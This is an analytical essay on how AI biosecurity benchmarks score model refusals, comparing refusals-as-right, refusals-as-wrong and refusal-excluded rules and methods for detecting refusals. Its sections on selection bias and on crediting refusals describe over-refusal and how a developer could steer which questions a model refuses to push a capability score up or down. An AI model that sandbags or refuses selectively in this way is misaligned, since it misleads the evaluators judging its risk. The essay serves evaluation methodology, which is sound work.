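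Two hypothetical models would each get 70% of any group of questions right. If refusals count as right answers, the first model, which refuses 5% of the test, scores 71.5%. The second refuses 35% and scores 80.5%, above an 80% threshold. The second model looks more dangerous because it is more cautious, even though both know the same amount.

Counting refusals as right answers can lead a developer into circular reasoning. Training a model to refuse more raises its score, and the high score then seems to confirm that the model needs the training. If refusals count as wrong answers, safeguards instead lower the score that is supposed to justify them.

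Counting refusals as right answers also creates a bad incentive for a developer that wants a low score, because it can lower the score by replacing refusals with answers, even worthless ones. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had picked a random letter each time it withheld an answer, its credited score would have fallen from 83.8% to about 69.7%. This would make nobody safer, and scientists would get guesses where the model had previously declined to answer.

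A refusal is also not good evidence that the model recognised something it knew. LatchBio found that agents refused routine tasks full of words such as "pathogen" more often than hazardous tasks worded in blander language. A provider block is even weaker evidence, because a filter can stop a question before the model produces any answer.

The Rosalind results offer a rough check on how many of its refused questions GPT-5.5 could have answered correctly. GPT-5.5's range is 78.3% to somewhere above 84.1%. Rosalind, which OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5 and which refuses less, scored 81.1%. If both models could answer the same questions and Rosalind refused none, GPT-5.5 could have correctly answered fewer than half of the questions it refused. But Rosalind had extra biology training, may still have refused some of these questions, and beat GPT-5.5 by less than two questions out of 60, so the comparison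 is only weak evidence that full credit is too generous.

### Trends and headlines

A series of refusals-as-right scores can follow changes in refusal training as easily as changes in knowledge. From GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5, the original score rose by 13.3 points, but the credited score probably rose far less. OpenAI suspects that the difference between Terra's 84.1% and GPT-5.5's higher result is noise, so GPT-5.5 was probably not far above 84.1%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking already had 83.8%. A reader would infer a large jump in dangerous knowledge from the original score and almost none from the credited score. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 withheld far fewer answers, perhaps 6% or a little more, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Neither series shows how much GPT-5.5 also learned.

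OpenAI's other safety tests also point to changes in caution between releases. They measure how often a model responds safely to risky biology prompts, either by refusing or by keeping its answer general. In the August card, the share of safe responses to dual-use prompts was 95.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 92.6% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 91.1% for the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.5% for the August version. These figures show that caution can fall and recover within a few months, though they are not refusal rates on the Gryphon test. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. A change like that could lower a score that counts refusals as right answers, even if the model knows just as much.

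The ranking within the GPT-5.6 family is also odd. In July, Sol, the largest of the three models, came first among them on the virology questions and on both open-ended laboratory tests, but the smaller Terra came first on the Gryphon test, where refusals earn credit. In August, Luna was an even less likely winner on the Gryphon test, beating Sol. The smaller models would produce this pattern if they refused more often, but Luna gave slightly fewer safe replies than Sol in OpenAI's safety tests, which counts against that explanation. The test has 60 questions and the scores are close, so chance alone may explain the ranking.

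Readers can also mistake the credited score for proof of skill. "GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.1%, above the expert baseline" is accurate, but a salesperson or a worried commentator could easily leave out that the score counts refusals as correct. Comparisons over time are especially risky. In 2025 OpenAI reported that no tested model beat the experts' 80%, and in 2026 it reported that several did. Part of that change comes from crediting refusals.

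### When the model refuses too much

The range between the two scores is useful only when refusals are fairly rare. Before GPT-5's release, SecureBio tested it on a set of agent tasks and long-form questions, and the version with safeguards refused every prompt. Counting refusals as wrong gives that version a score of 0%, and counting them as right gives 100%, so the range doesn't narrow down how well it could do the tasks.

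SecureBio also had a helpful-only version of the model. According to the GPT-5 card, that version scored 97.5% on designing DNA fragments for a common assembly method, but only 15% on programming a laboratory robot to carry out such an assembly, below the human baseline of 22%. Giving full credit for refusals would have been nearly accurate on the first task but would have greatly overstated the model's ability on the second.

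Fable 5's results on RareBench are almost as uninformative, since it scores 0.4% when refusals count as wrong and 99.7% when they count as right. An assessor who always acted on the higher score would have to treat the model as nearly perfect at diagnosis. Caution is not a reason to rely on that score instead of a separate test that measures the model's ability directly.

### Whether publishing both scores is enough

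A defender of the rule could accept all of this and reply that anyone who publishes the upper score should publish the lower one too. Readers could then see the gap and draw their own conclusions.

This works when both scores fall on the same side of the threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro originally scored 81.67%. Counting refusals as correct could only raise that score, so the model was above the 80% threshold under either rule. If both scores had been below 80%, the test would have ruled the ability out just as clearly.

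GPT-5.5 Instant had one Gryphon score above the passing mark and one below it, depending on how OpenAI scored refusals. On the other three tests, it beat the experts in virology and fell short in both open-ended laboratory tests, so it passed either one or two of the four tests. OpenAI treated the model as "High" and applied the stronger safeguards. That may well have been wise, but OpenAI does not explain in the card how the four results led to the decision, and the two Gryphon scores could have supported either outcome.

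The scoring rule may have mattered more by July. OpenAI counted three of its four tests, including Gryphon, as above their thresholds for GPT-5.6. If the models scored below 80% on Gryphon with refusals counted as wrong, as GPT-5.5 did, only two of the four would have been above. In the August card, OpenAI mentions a "majority rule" for combining the tests at its higher "Critical" threshold. Under a similar rule at the "High" threshold, counting refusals as right would have turned a tie into a majority. But OpenAI also considered red-teaming (attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour) and outside evaluations, and it called the rating precautionary, so it might have made the same decision if refusals had counted as wrong.

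The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of rule. For the other three tests, the July card uses the score of an 80th-percentile expert. On the Gryphon test that threshold would be 63%, which GPT-5.4 Thinking would pass under both rules. The stricter consensus baseline falls inside the model's range of scores. If the 60 questions are a sample of all the questions OpenAI might have asked, a score near 80% also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, much more than the distance between Terra's score and the threshold.

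When the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the share of refused questions the model needed to answer correctly to reach it is more informative than the range. This share is the gap between the original score and the threshold, divided by the refusal rate. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it is 15/18.8, or about 80%. GPT-5.5 was only 1.7 points short and refused at least 5.8% of the questions, so it needed to get at most 29% of the refused questions right, barely better than random guessing. Both models' ranges include the 80% threshold, but the case for treating GPT-5.5 as above it is much stronger. GPT-5.4 Thinking would have reached it only by doing about as well on the refused questions as on the ones it answered, of which it got about 80% right.

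## Leaving refused questions out of the score

The refusal-corrected score, C/(N − R), assumes a model would do as well on the questions it refused as on the rest. If OpenAI's original score counts refusals as wrong, GPT-5.4 Thinking needed to do about that well on the refused questions to reach OpenAI's 80% mark, since its refusal-corrected score is 65/81.2, or almost exactly 80%. SecureBio uses this rule, under the same name, to compare models on its knowledge tests. The rule is appealing because evaluators have to detect refusals but don't have to decide how much credit to give them.

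### The case for scoring only the answers

The two hypothetical models described earlier would each get 70% of the test right if they answered everything, but one refuses 5% of the questions and the other refuses 35%. Counting refusals as right puts the model that refuses more 9 points ahead, and counting them as wrong puts it 21 points behind. Leaving refusals out gives both models 70%, so the extra refusals neither raise nor lower the score.

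The same reasoning applies to provider blocks. If a filter stops a fifth of the questions regardless of how hard they are for the model, the remaining four-fifths are a fair sample of the test. Leaving out the blocked questions then makes the score a little noisier but doesn't bias it. A filter that reacts to certain words would work like this if the questions containing those words were no harder than the rest.

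Even when the answered questions are not a fair sample, the score still measures the share of the model's answers that are right. Wen and colleagues list the same formula as "reliable accuracy", a measure of how far people can trust a model's answers. A virologist reading a model's answer needs this number more than either of the others, because she can take a refused question elsewhere but can't tell which answers are wrong.

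### How abstaining from doubt differs

LAB-Bench, the 2024 predecessor of LABBench2, also let models decline. Its LitQA2 questions, which require finding and reading particular research papers, include the option "Insufficient information to answer this question". *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), which tested literature-search agents, graded that choice "Unsure" unless it was the correct answer. It reported both accuracy and precision.

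In the usual definitions, accuracy is the number of right answers divided by all questions, precision is the number of right answers divided by the questions answered, and coverage is the share of questions answered. Accuracy is therefore precision multiplied by coverage. An early agent called PaperQA had an accuracy of 36.7% and a precision of 76.5%, so on these definitions it answered about 48% of the questions. (LABBench2 mostly asks open-response questions, which have no list of options to put "insufficient information" in, and Laurent and colleagues report its results as accuracy.)

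Precision has the same formula as the refusal-corrected score, with abstentions in place of refusals, but the two should be interpreted differently. A model that abstains when unsure tends to skip the questions it is more likely to get wrong. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could assist misuse, to test a commercial model that gives a probability for each answer option. The model got 85.2% of all the questions right. When they withheld the 40% on which it was least confident, it got 97.1% of the rest right, which implies that it was right on only about 67% of the withheld questions.

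The 12-point increase reflects a useful skill, since the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The skill varies with the material. On LitQA2, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 40.2% to 47.9%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that withholding low-confidence answers often halved the error rate on two tests of scientific claims, including PubMedQA.

A safety refusal involves no such judgement about the answer. If a model refuses a question because it mentions a virus, the remaining questions may be easier for it, harder or about the same. A high refusal-corrected score is therefore not evidence that the model knows its own limits or that it would have scored as well on the whole test. An assessor who read 97.1% as the share of WMDP-Bio that the model knows would overestimate that share by 12 points.

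Precision can mislead in the same way when a model abstains too readily. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on Arctic science, using some questions with no correct option. ChatGPT Astra was right in 54.0% of the answers it gave, compared with between 26% and 38% for the other seven models. But it declined 68.6% of the test, including 63.0% of the questions that had a correct option.

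### Selection bias

A sample suffers from selection bias when the way its members got into it makes it unrepresentative. Let *r* again be the refusal rate, *a* the refusal-corrected score and *p̄* the share of refused questions that the model would have got right. With every question answered, it would have scored (1 − *r*)*a* + *r* × *p̄*. The error in the refusal-corrected score is therefore

*a* − [(1 − *r*)*a* + *r* × *p̄*] = *r*(*a* − *p̄*).

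The error is zero only if the model refused nothing or if the refused and answered questions were equally hard for the model. In the invented example from the start, the model refused 20 of 100 questions and got 75% of the others right, so its refusal-corrected score is 75%. If it had answered the refused questions and got half of them right, its score on the full test would have been 70%, which makes the refusal-corrected score 5 points too high. If it had got all of them right, its full score would have been 80%, and the refusal-corrected score would be 5 points too low.

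Suppose a test has *n* questions, the model averages *b* on all but one of them, and it has probability *p* of getting the last one right. Its expected average is *b* − (*b* − *p*)/*n* if it answers the last question and *b* if it refuses, so refusing raises the expected score whenever *p* is below *b*. A model that averages 75% on the other questions gains by refusing one it has a 60% chance of getting right, even though it would probably have answered correctly.

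When refused questions are left out of the score, a developer could raise or lower it by choosing which questions the model refuses. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on a test's 50 easy questions and 30% of the time on its 50 hard ones. Its expected score is 60% if it answers everything, 90% if it refuses the hard questions, and 30% if it refuses the easy ones. A company that wants to impress scientists would have the model refuse the hard questions, while one that wants to stay under a capability threshold would have it refuse the easy ones. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) describes a similar way to inflate scores in tests of computer-written reports, where a system can raise its precision by leaving facts out. Requiring the reports to cover the important facts changed the ranking.

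In practice, the questions a system declines can be far from a random sample. *An auditable agentic pipeline for variant-to-gene prioritisation, validated against orthogonal functional evidence* (2026) includes a test of Open Targets, a resource that predicts which gene is responsible when a stretch of DNA is linked to a disease. Open Targets made a prediction at 219 of 296 sites and was right at 49.3% of them. At the other 77 sites, the evaluators used the first gene in its stored list, which was right 17 times (22%). Including these answers lowers the overall score to 42.2%. Taking the first gene on a list is a cruder method than a real prediction, which explains some of the gap, but the sites without predictions were probably harder too.

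It is hard to guess which way safety refusals bias the score. Questions about dangerous pathogens may be harder than average because they are specialised, or easier because the methods are well documented. Fable 5's refusals on MedQA seem to have caused little bias, based on a check that few evaluators have available. Crediting the model with only those refused questions that three other models all got right already brings it within three points of its refusal-corrected score.

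*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, found that one model declined a quarter of the items in a grading task while another declined none, although both received identical prompts. Rewording an item could also change whether a model answered it. Two scores that leave out refused questions may therefore cover different questions, even for the same model and test, so the study reports worst-case bounds beside the score.

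### ABC-Bench under all three rules

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much real models' results can differ between scoring rules. It gave eight models three tasks to carry out as agents. In Fragment Design, the agent must design pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In Liquid Handling Robot, it must write a program that makes a robot do the joining. Screening Evasion tests whether an agent could get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on the orders they receive.

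Each model attempted each task in ten runs, each with up to ten variations of the task (called samples). An attempt earned partial credit for each criterion it met. The evaluators left refused samples out of the average. One asterisk beside a score means the model refused at least half of the samples, two asterisks mean at least 90%, and a dagger means all of them.

Fragment Design can be re-scored using the published refusal rates. The last column below gives the published scores. The two columns before it are calculated from rounded figures, with every refused sample scored as 0 in one column and 1 in the other.

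| Model | Refused | Refusals as wrong | Refusals as right | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
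| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first when refusals are left out of the score, but sixth, far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when they count as wrong. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score more than twice the human expert average of 0.33 on the samples they answered, but barely above it when refusals count as wrong.

To match Gemini's 0.94 over the whole task, Opus 4.6 would have needed to average about 0.90 on the samples it refused. That is plausible for a model that scored perfectly on the rest. Whether it would have done so depends on why it refused some samples and completed others, which is not clear from the scores.

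GPT-5.4 and both Claude 4.6 models refused every Screening Evasion sample. They score 0 if refusals count as wrong and 1 if refusals count as right, and they have no score if refusals are left out. Gemini leads the remaining models with 0.78. A reader could easily conclude that Gemini is the most capable model on this task, even though three of its strongest rivals have no score.

Averaging the scores across tasks would make the problem worse. Opus 4.6 would average 0.95 over the two tasks it has scores for and Gemini 0.91 over all three, so Opus 4.6 would seem the better agent. On the two tasks that both models attempted, however, Gemini averages 0.97 and Opus 4.6 averages 0.95. Gemini's overall average is lower only because it includes the third task, on which the models generally did worst. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues sensibly report the tasks separately.

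They also give no Screening Evasion score for Claude Opus 4, which refused 90% of the samples. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does report a score for a model that refused even more often. The benchmark measures how hazardous a model's proposed mutations are, on a scale where zero is the average of all the mutations measured in the laboratory. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of 90 attempts and scored 0.754 on the other three, the highest of 15 models. When each refusal counted as zero, it came last with 0.025.

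Easier tasks could explain the 0.754. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that they cannot, because the results of every task were put on a common scale, but a common scale doesn't make every task equally easy for a model. Three attempts are also too few to support a ranking. When the team scored the designs that the models proposed before using any tools, Fable 5 was tenth of the 15 on the attempts it answered.

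### GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's knowledge tests

SecureBio faced a milder form of the same problem in April 2026, when it compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with older models on VCT and three other knowledge tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) contains practical questions about pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers standard laboratory methods. World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 open-response questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have.

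| Test | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 refused | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | 0% | none |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
| MBCT | 56.2% | 0% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over half) |
| WCB | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 (each refused about 16%) |

(The ranking itself is out of date. SecureBio later found that a launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model it had tested before on three of its four knowledge tests.)

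Every model that beat GPT-5.5 refused more of the test. Those models were therefore scored on a different set of questions, though this doesn't prove that the difference put them ahead. The pre-release model answered nearly everything with its biology filter off. GPT-5.4's refusals on another SecureBio test included provider blocks, and its refusals on HPCT probably did too.

Claude Opus 4's lead on HPCT means very little. It answered less than a tenth of the test, so it would score below 10% if refusals counted as wrong and above 90% if they counted as right. Even without selection bias, a score based on so few answers is noisy. If a model answered ten questions on a 100-question test and got 70% of them right, the standard error would be about 14 points, and repeating the same ten questions would do little to reduce it.

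GPT-5.4 is harder to judge because it answered 65% of HPCT, and there is no evidence of how it would have done on the rest. It scores higher than GPT-5.5 when refusals are left out, but when they are counted as wrong, it could do so only if almost all its answers were right.

SecureBio warns readers about this on its charts. It makes a model's point transparent if the model refused more than 25% of a test, and on the HPCT chart it adds a warning sign if the model refused more than 90%. The marks work well for Opus 4, since anyone who looks at the HPCT chart will see that something is wrong with its score. They are less helpful for GPT-5.4, because a transparent point shows that the score is doubtful but not how far off it might be or in which direction.

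The chart marks no models on WCB, because a 16% refusal rate is below the limit for a mark, but the scoring rule still affects the ranking. With refusals left out, GPT-5.2 Pro leads with 63.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 57.2%, GPT-5.2 with 56.2% and GPT-5.5 with 53.2%. If refusals counted as wrong, GPT-5.5 would move from fourth place to second. Calculated from rounded figures, the scores would be about 53% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 51% for GPT-5.5, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 47% for GPT-5.2.

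A further calculation suggests that GPT-5.4 probably knows more than GPT-5.5 in this case. If GPT-5.5 would have done as well on its few refused questions as on those it answered, GPT-5.4 would have needed to get only about 32% of its own refused questions right to match GPT-5.5's score on the whole test. GPT-5.4 got 57% of its answered questions right, so its refused questions would have to be much harder than those for GPT-5.5 to score higher overall.

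### Flags, minimums and shared questions

Flags such as SecureBio's are easy to add and prevent the worst mistakes, but any cut-off is arbitrary. GPT-5.4's 28% refusal rate on Fragment Design gets no asterisk in ABC-Bench, where flags start at 50%, but the same rate would make the point transparent on the GPT-5.5 charts. The largest possible error depends on the score as well as the refusal rate. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and refuses 25% of the questions, its refusal-corrected score could be up to 15 points too high or 10 points too low. Rival models are often only two or three points apart, so even a 5% refusal rate can put their order in doubt. Printing the refusal rate beside every score is more useful than a flag because readers can then work out the largest possible error themselves.

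A stricter remedy is to publish a score only if the model answered a minimum share of the test. SecureBio does something similar in its text, where it says that GPT-5.5 scored higher on MBCT than any leading model that answered more than half of the questions. For personality questionnaires completed by language models, *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) requires valid answers to at least 14 of the 16 items (87.5%) for each trait. This rule removed 5 of one model's 15 questionnaires, although only 37 of its 1,500 responses were explicit refusals. The same minimum would remove four of the eight models from the Fragment Design table, including the one in first place.

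Requiring models to answer a minimum share of questions limits selection bias but doesn't eliminate it. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a model that had to answer 75% of the test could still refuse 25 of the hard ones and raise its expected score from 60% to 70%. A developer could also avoid an unwanted score by making the model refuse so many questions that it no longer qualifies for one. Safety assessors have to treat a missing score as meaning that the model's ability is unknown, because an empty cell in a table can easily be mistaken for a sign that the model is safe.

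Comparing models only on the questions that all of them answered deals with selection more directly, because every model is then scored on the same questions. It would also remove the distortion in BioSecBench-Function, where Claude Opus 4.8 seemed far better in one harness than in another because it refused tasks in the first that it attempted and failed in the second.

Researchers in other fields already leave out refused questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) excludes two questions about veterinary dilemmas from its main comparison because some providers' models refuse them, and uses the remaining 18. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing the two questions partway through the study, and later refused nearly all of 480 attempts under two settings and none under a third. An evaluator who repeated the comparison a month later, or changed one setting, might have to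 use a different set of questions.

The set of questions that every model answered also shrinks as more models are compared. If five models each independently refused 20% of a test, about 33% of the questions would remain (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real refusals overlap, which leaves more, but a single very cautious model can still remove most of the questions. Including Claude Opus 4 would leave less than a tenth of HPCT and none of Screening Evasion. Comparing models two at a time keeps more questions but can produce a circular result, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

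More seriously, the omitted questions are likely to be the ones an assessor cares about most. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' answers with those of Europeans in a large survey, omits every question that at least one model refused completely. These include the two questions that human respondents declined most often, one on their political position and one on sexual harassment. A biology test restricted in this way would lose its most alarming questions first, so it would compare models fairly, but mostly on questions that raise little concern. Outsiders couldn't make this comparison anyway for HPCT, MBCT or WCB, which SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes as non-public.

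Evaluators can also check how much their conclusions depend on the missing answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, leaves refusals out, then repeats the analysis after replacing each refusal with the most common response to that question. In a knowledge test, the evaluator could instead use the model's average score on the questions it answered about the same topic. If the ranking stays the same under several reasonable ways of replacing refusals, readers can have more confidence in it.

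Repeated runs are a better way to fill in the missing scores. Some models in ABC-Bench refused a sample in one run and completed it in another, so the completed runs are evidence about the refused ones. Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each. It answers the easy one correctly every time. It refuses the hard one eight times and gets one of its two answers right. Pooling all the answers gives 11 out of 12, or 92%. Scoring each question separately gives 100% and 50%, which average to 75%, much closer to what the model can do on the pair. This method needs no extra testing and removes the bias that arises when a model refuses hard questions more often than easy ones, provided that it answers each question at least occasionally. It can't produce a Screening Evasion score for GPT-5.4 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which never answered.

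## How evaluators decide that a response is a refusal

Every scoring rule except refusals-as-wrong depends on the number of refusals, so miscounting them changes the score. In the earlier invented case, the model got 60 of 100 questions right and refused 20. If a program detects only 11 of those refusals and counts the other nine as wrong answers, the refusal-corrected score falls from 75% to 60/89, or about 67%, and the refusals-as-right score falls from 80% to 71%. The refusals-as-wrong score stays at 60%.

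Evaluators look for refusals by reading the codes that providers return, searching replies for stock phrases, or having a second model read the transcript. Many combine these methods.

### Codes from the provider

When a provider blocks an answer, it normally returns a code. To score BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues first check for this code and record a refusal if it is "refusal" or "content_filter". The code comes from the provider's own software, so it should seldom be wrong about whether a block occurred.

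The codes that providers return when they block a request don't capture refusals written by the model itself. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the prompts that BioTIER's makers think a model should refuse, and none of those refusals were provider blocks. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July, it refused 73.5%, and almost all the refusals were blocks. An evaluator who relied on codes alone would have concluded that the model went from refusing none of the prompts to refusing nearly three-quarters of them.

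### Stock phrases

The simplest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", but this can easily flag ordinary answers. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024), a study of weaknesses in models' refusals, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "instead of", "helpful" and "important to note". Advice to use one buffer instead of another would have counted. The study also had ChatGPT judge the replies. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't", so the search would label "I don't know" a refusal, although it is an abstention. In that study, people read the replies afterwards to confirm the labels.

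Phrase lists also miss refusals that are worded in unexpected ways. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked their detection methods against human labels on 200 replies to requests for toxin proteins. The human labelers identified 94 refusals. Phrase matching found 53 of these and wrongly flagged four other replies, so it would have put the refusal rate at 28.5% instead of 47%. An evaluator who checked only the flagged replies would have missed this error, because 93% of them were refusals.

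An earlier paper, *SCANS* (2024), concluded that phrase matching was enough after comparing it with the judgements of three hired annotators on replies from two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. But the experiment had altered the models' internal activity, which seemed to make the wording of their refusals more fixed. Phrase matching probably works less well on newer models that steer the user towards a safer topic without apologising.

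### A second model as judge

A model that reads the whole reply can recognise a refusal in any wording. Some evaluators use a small classifier trained for this purpose, and others prompt a general-purpose model. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, warns that ready-made classifiers are trained on generic data and may not recognise a particular application's refusals.

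Two other studies compared automated labels with human ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested phrase matching and a classifier called WildGuard on replies to XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested a general-purpose model as a judge on 100 replies.

| Study | Phrase matching and people | Model judge and people | People with one another |
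|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | 77.5% (kappa 0.54) | 90.0% (kappa 0.80) | kappa 0.81 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% (kappa 0.80) | 96.3% (kappa 0.93) | 89.7–95.3% |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | – | 95.0% (kappa 0.86) | kappa 1.00 |

Each percentage is the share of replies on which the labels agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this share for agreement by chance. It equals (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. (The 0.54 is calculated from the counts above.) The correction matters because 77 of the 100 replies in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* did not comply with the request. A judge that called every reply a refusal would have agreed with people 77% of the time, but its kappa would have been zero.

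Model judges did better than phrase matching in both studies that tried the two methods, and they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. These figures may be somewhat too high. The XSTest comparison used only the replies on which the human annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. The perfect human agreement in the last row is between two of the paper's authors, who presumably knew the categories well.

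Even 90% agreement leaves 20 of 200 labels in dispute, which could easily reverse the order of two models whose scores are a few points apart. Quan and colleagues estimated that errors by their judge changed their final measure of risk by at most 1.5 percentage points. That measure counts only replies that contain a plausible toxin sequence, so a refusal that the judge misses would normally score nothing. The same error can change a score that is corrected for refusals.

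Judges can also fail in ways that phrase matching can't. *Think Before Refusal* points out that a judge may itself refuse to assess a reply, which seems a real risk with transcripts about pathogens. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a small study built over one weekend, found that a bug in the step that combined the judges' verdicts had labelled 29 of 75 replies from Google's small Gemma 2 model as refusals. DeLeeuw rechecked the stored replies by matching text patterns and found no refusals.

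Marshall and colleagues use three models from different companies as judges and take the majority vote, to reduce the influence of any one judge. The three agreed on about 96% of the replies they judged, but they could all be making the same mistake. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers protein-design prompts, also used three judges and flagged 257 cases in which each gave a different label. In 256 of them, the judges disagreed only about whether the refusal was direct, indirect or unresponsive.

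A model's refusal rate also depends on which kinds of refusal the evaluator counts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a model that anyone can download, uses two definitions. On World Class Bio, a reply counts as a refusal only if the model explicitly says it is unwilling to answer. On BioTIER, generic replies also count, as they do for Marshall and colleagues. Beam's refusal rate on World Class Bio was 4.9%, and excluding refusals raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. If Beam gave any generic replies on that benchmark, counting them as refusals would raise both the refusal rate and the score that excludes refusals.

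BioTIER results also vary between evaluators. On the March 2026 version of the test, OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B correctly refused 47.1% of the high-risk prompts when Marshall and colleagues tested it, and 61.3% when Reflection AI did. The published model doesn't change, so the 14-point gap probably comes from how the two teams ran it and labelled its replies. They used different juries and may have used different settings, but neither measured how much each difference contributed.

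### Refusals that come with an answer

All these methods treat each reply as either a refusal or an answer, but SecureBio's ABLE test produced many replies that were both. The test has nine tasks that follow a protein-design workflow, from planning and preparing files to choosing tools and ranking results. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times on the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the provider's biology filter off, so every refusal came from the model itself.

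GPT-5.5 often refused, but it sometimes continued with the task after refusing. In one run, when asked to choose a design tool, it said it couldn't recommend one for the stated purpose, then listed suitable tools as general information, including correct answers. In some runs of a file-preparation task, it refused and then completed part or all of the work. It stated a refusal in every run of the planning task, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the marking criteria for the original.

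The scores confirm this. A run can earn at most full marks, so if refused runs earned nothing, the average score over all runs could not exceed the share of runs without a refusal. On several tasks it did. If *A* is the average score over all runs and *r* is the share of runs with a refusal, the runs without one contribute at most 1 − *r* to the average. The refused runs must therefore have averaged at least

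(*A* − (1 − *r*))/*r*.

If, for example, 60% of runs contained a refusal and the overall score was 55%, the other 40% of runs could have contributed at most 40 points. The runs with a refusal must have contributed at least the remaining 15, which means they averaged at least 25% (15/60). On the planning task, every run contained a refusal (*r* = 1), so all the points came from runs with a refusal.

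SecureBio's refusal-corrected score leaves out every run with a refusal statement, including those that earned points. This is defensible, because counting runs where a model withheld part of its answer could make it look weaker than it is. But the rule also discards direct evidence of what the model can do. As a result, the planning task has no corrected score, even though the model produced much of what the task required. Those runs should especially interest a safety assessor, since a real user would have received the plan along with the refusal.

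ABLE also shows that a raw score does not always count refusals as wrong. A strict refusals-as-wrong rule would give GPT-5.5 zero on the planning task, but a grader that checks only for correct content gives it credit. The refusal-corrected score can then fall below the raw score if the refused runs earn more than the others, which is impossible when refusals earn nothing. By contrast, SecureBio's scoring of ABC-Bench counts partial answers that cite safety concerns as refusals. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of the Screening Evasion samples, and the overall score gives all of these zero, although the model usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

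The simplest solution is to record separately whether the model refused and how many points it earned. The points from a refused run are then a minimum estimate of what the model could have done in that run.

### Blocked, empty and unfinished runs

On BioTIER, Reflection AI counts a substantive answer as a non-refusal even if it is wrong, because the test measures willingness, not accuracy. A provider block or an empty reply counts as a refusal. A run that returns nothing because it was cut off or crashed scores zero, so it is scored like an answer on prompts the model should refuse and like a refusal on prompts it should answer.

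Marshall and colleagues are more careful with empty replies. If the model's written reasoning is available, the jury judges that instead. Only a reply with neither an answer nor reasoning automatically counts as a refusal, and some of those may still be technical faults.

Unfinished runs can affect a score more than refusals do. Beam passed 23 of its 28 completed runs on Fragment Design, or 82.1%. Reflection AI left out two other runs that reached the time limit after Beam repeatedly called tools incorrectly. These look like failures of ability, and counting them would lower the score to 23/30, or 76.7%. One of the 28 completed runs was a refusal, and leaving it out would raise the score only to 23/27, or 85.2%.

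A single study can score refusals differently on two benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested cybersecurity agents on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and BOTS v1, in which the agent investigates recorded attacks. On Cybench, refused runs count as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored 0%. On BOTS v1, the study reports the number of refusals separately and leaves the score unchanged, because an agent may refuse at one point and answer correctly later. Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 runs and earned 88.4% of the points.

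Kassianik and colleagues detect refusals from provider codes and stock phrases, and their software ends a run at the first refusal it detects. A false match could stop an agent that was about to succeed. Ending runs this way would also have hidden what GPT-5.5 did after refusals on ABLE.

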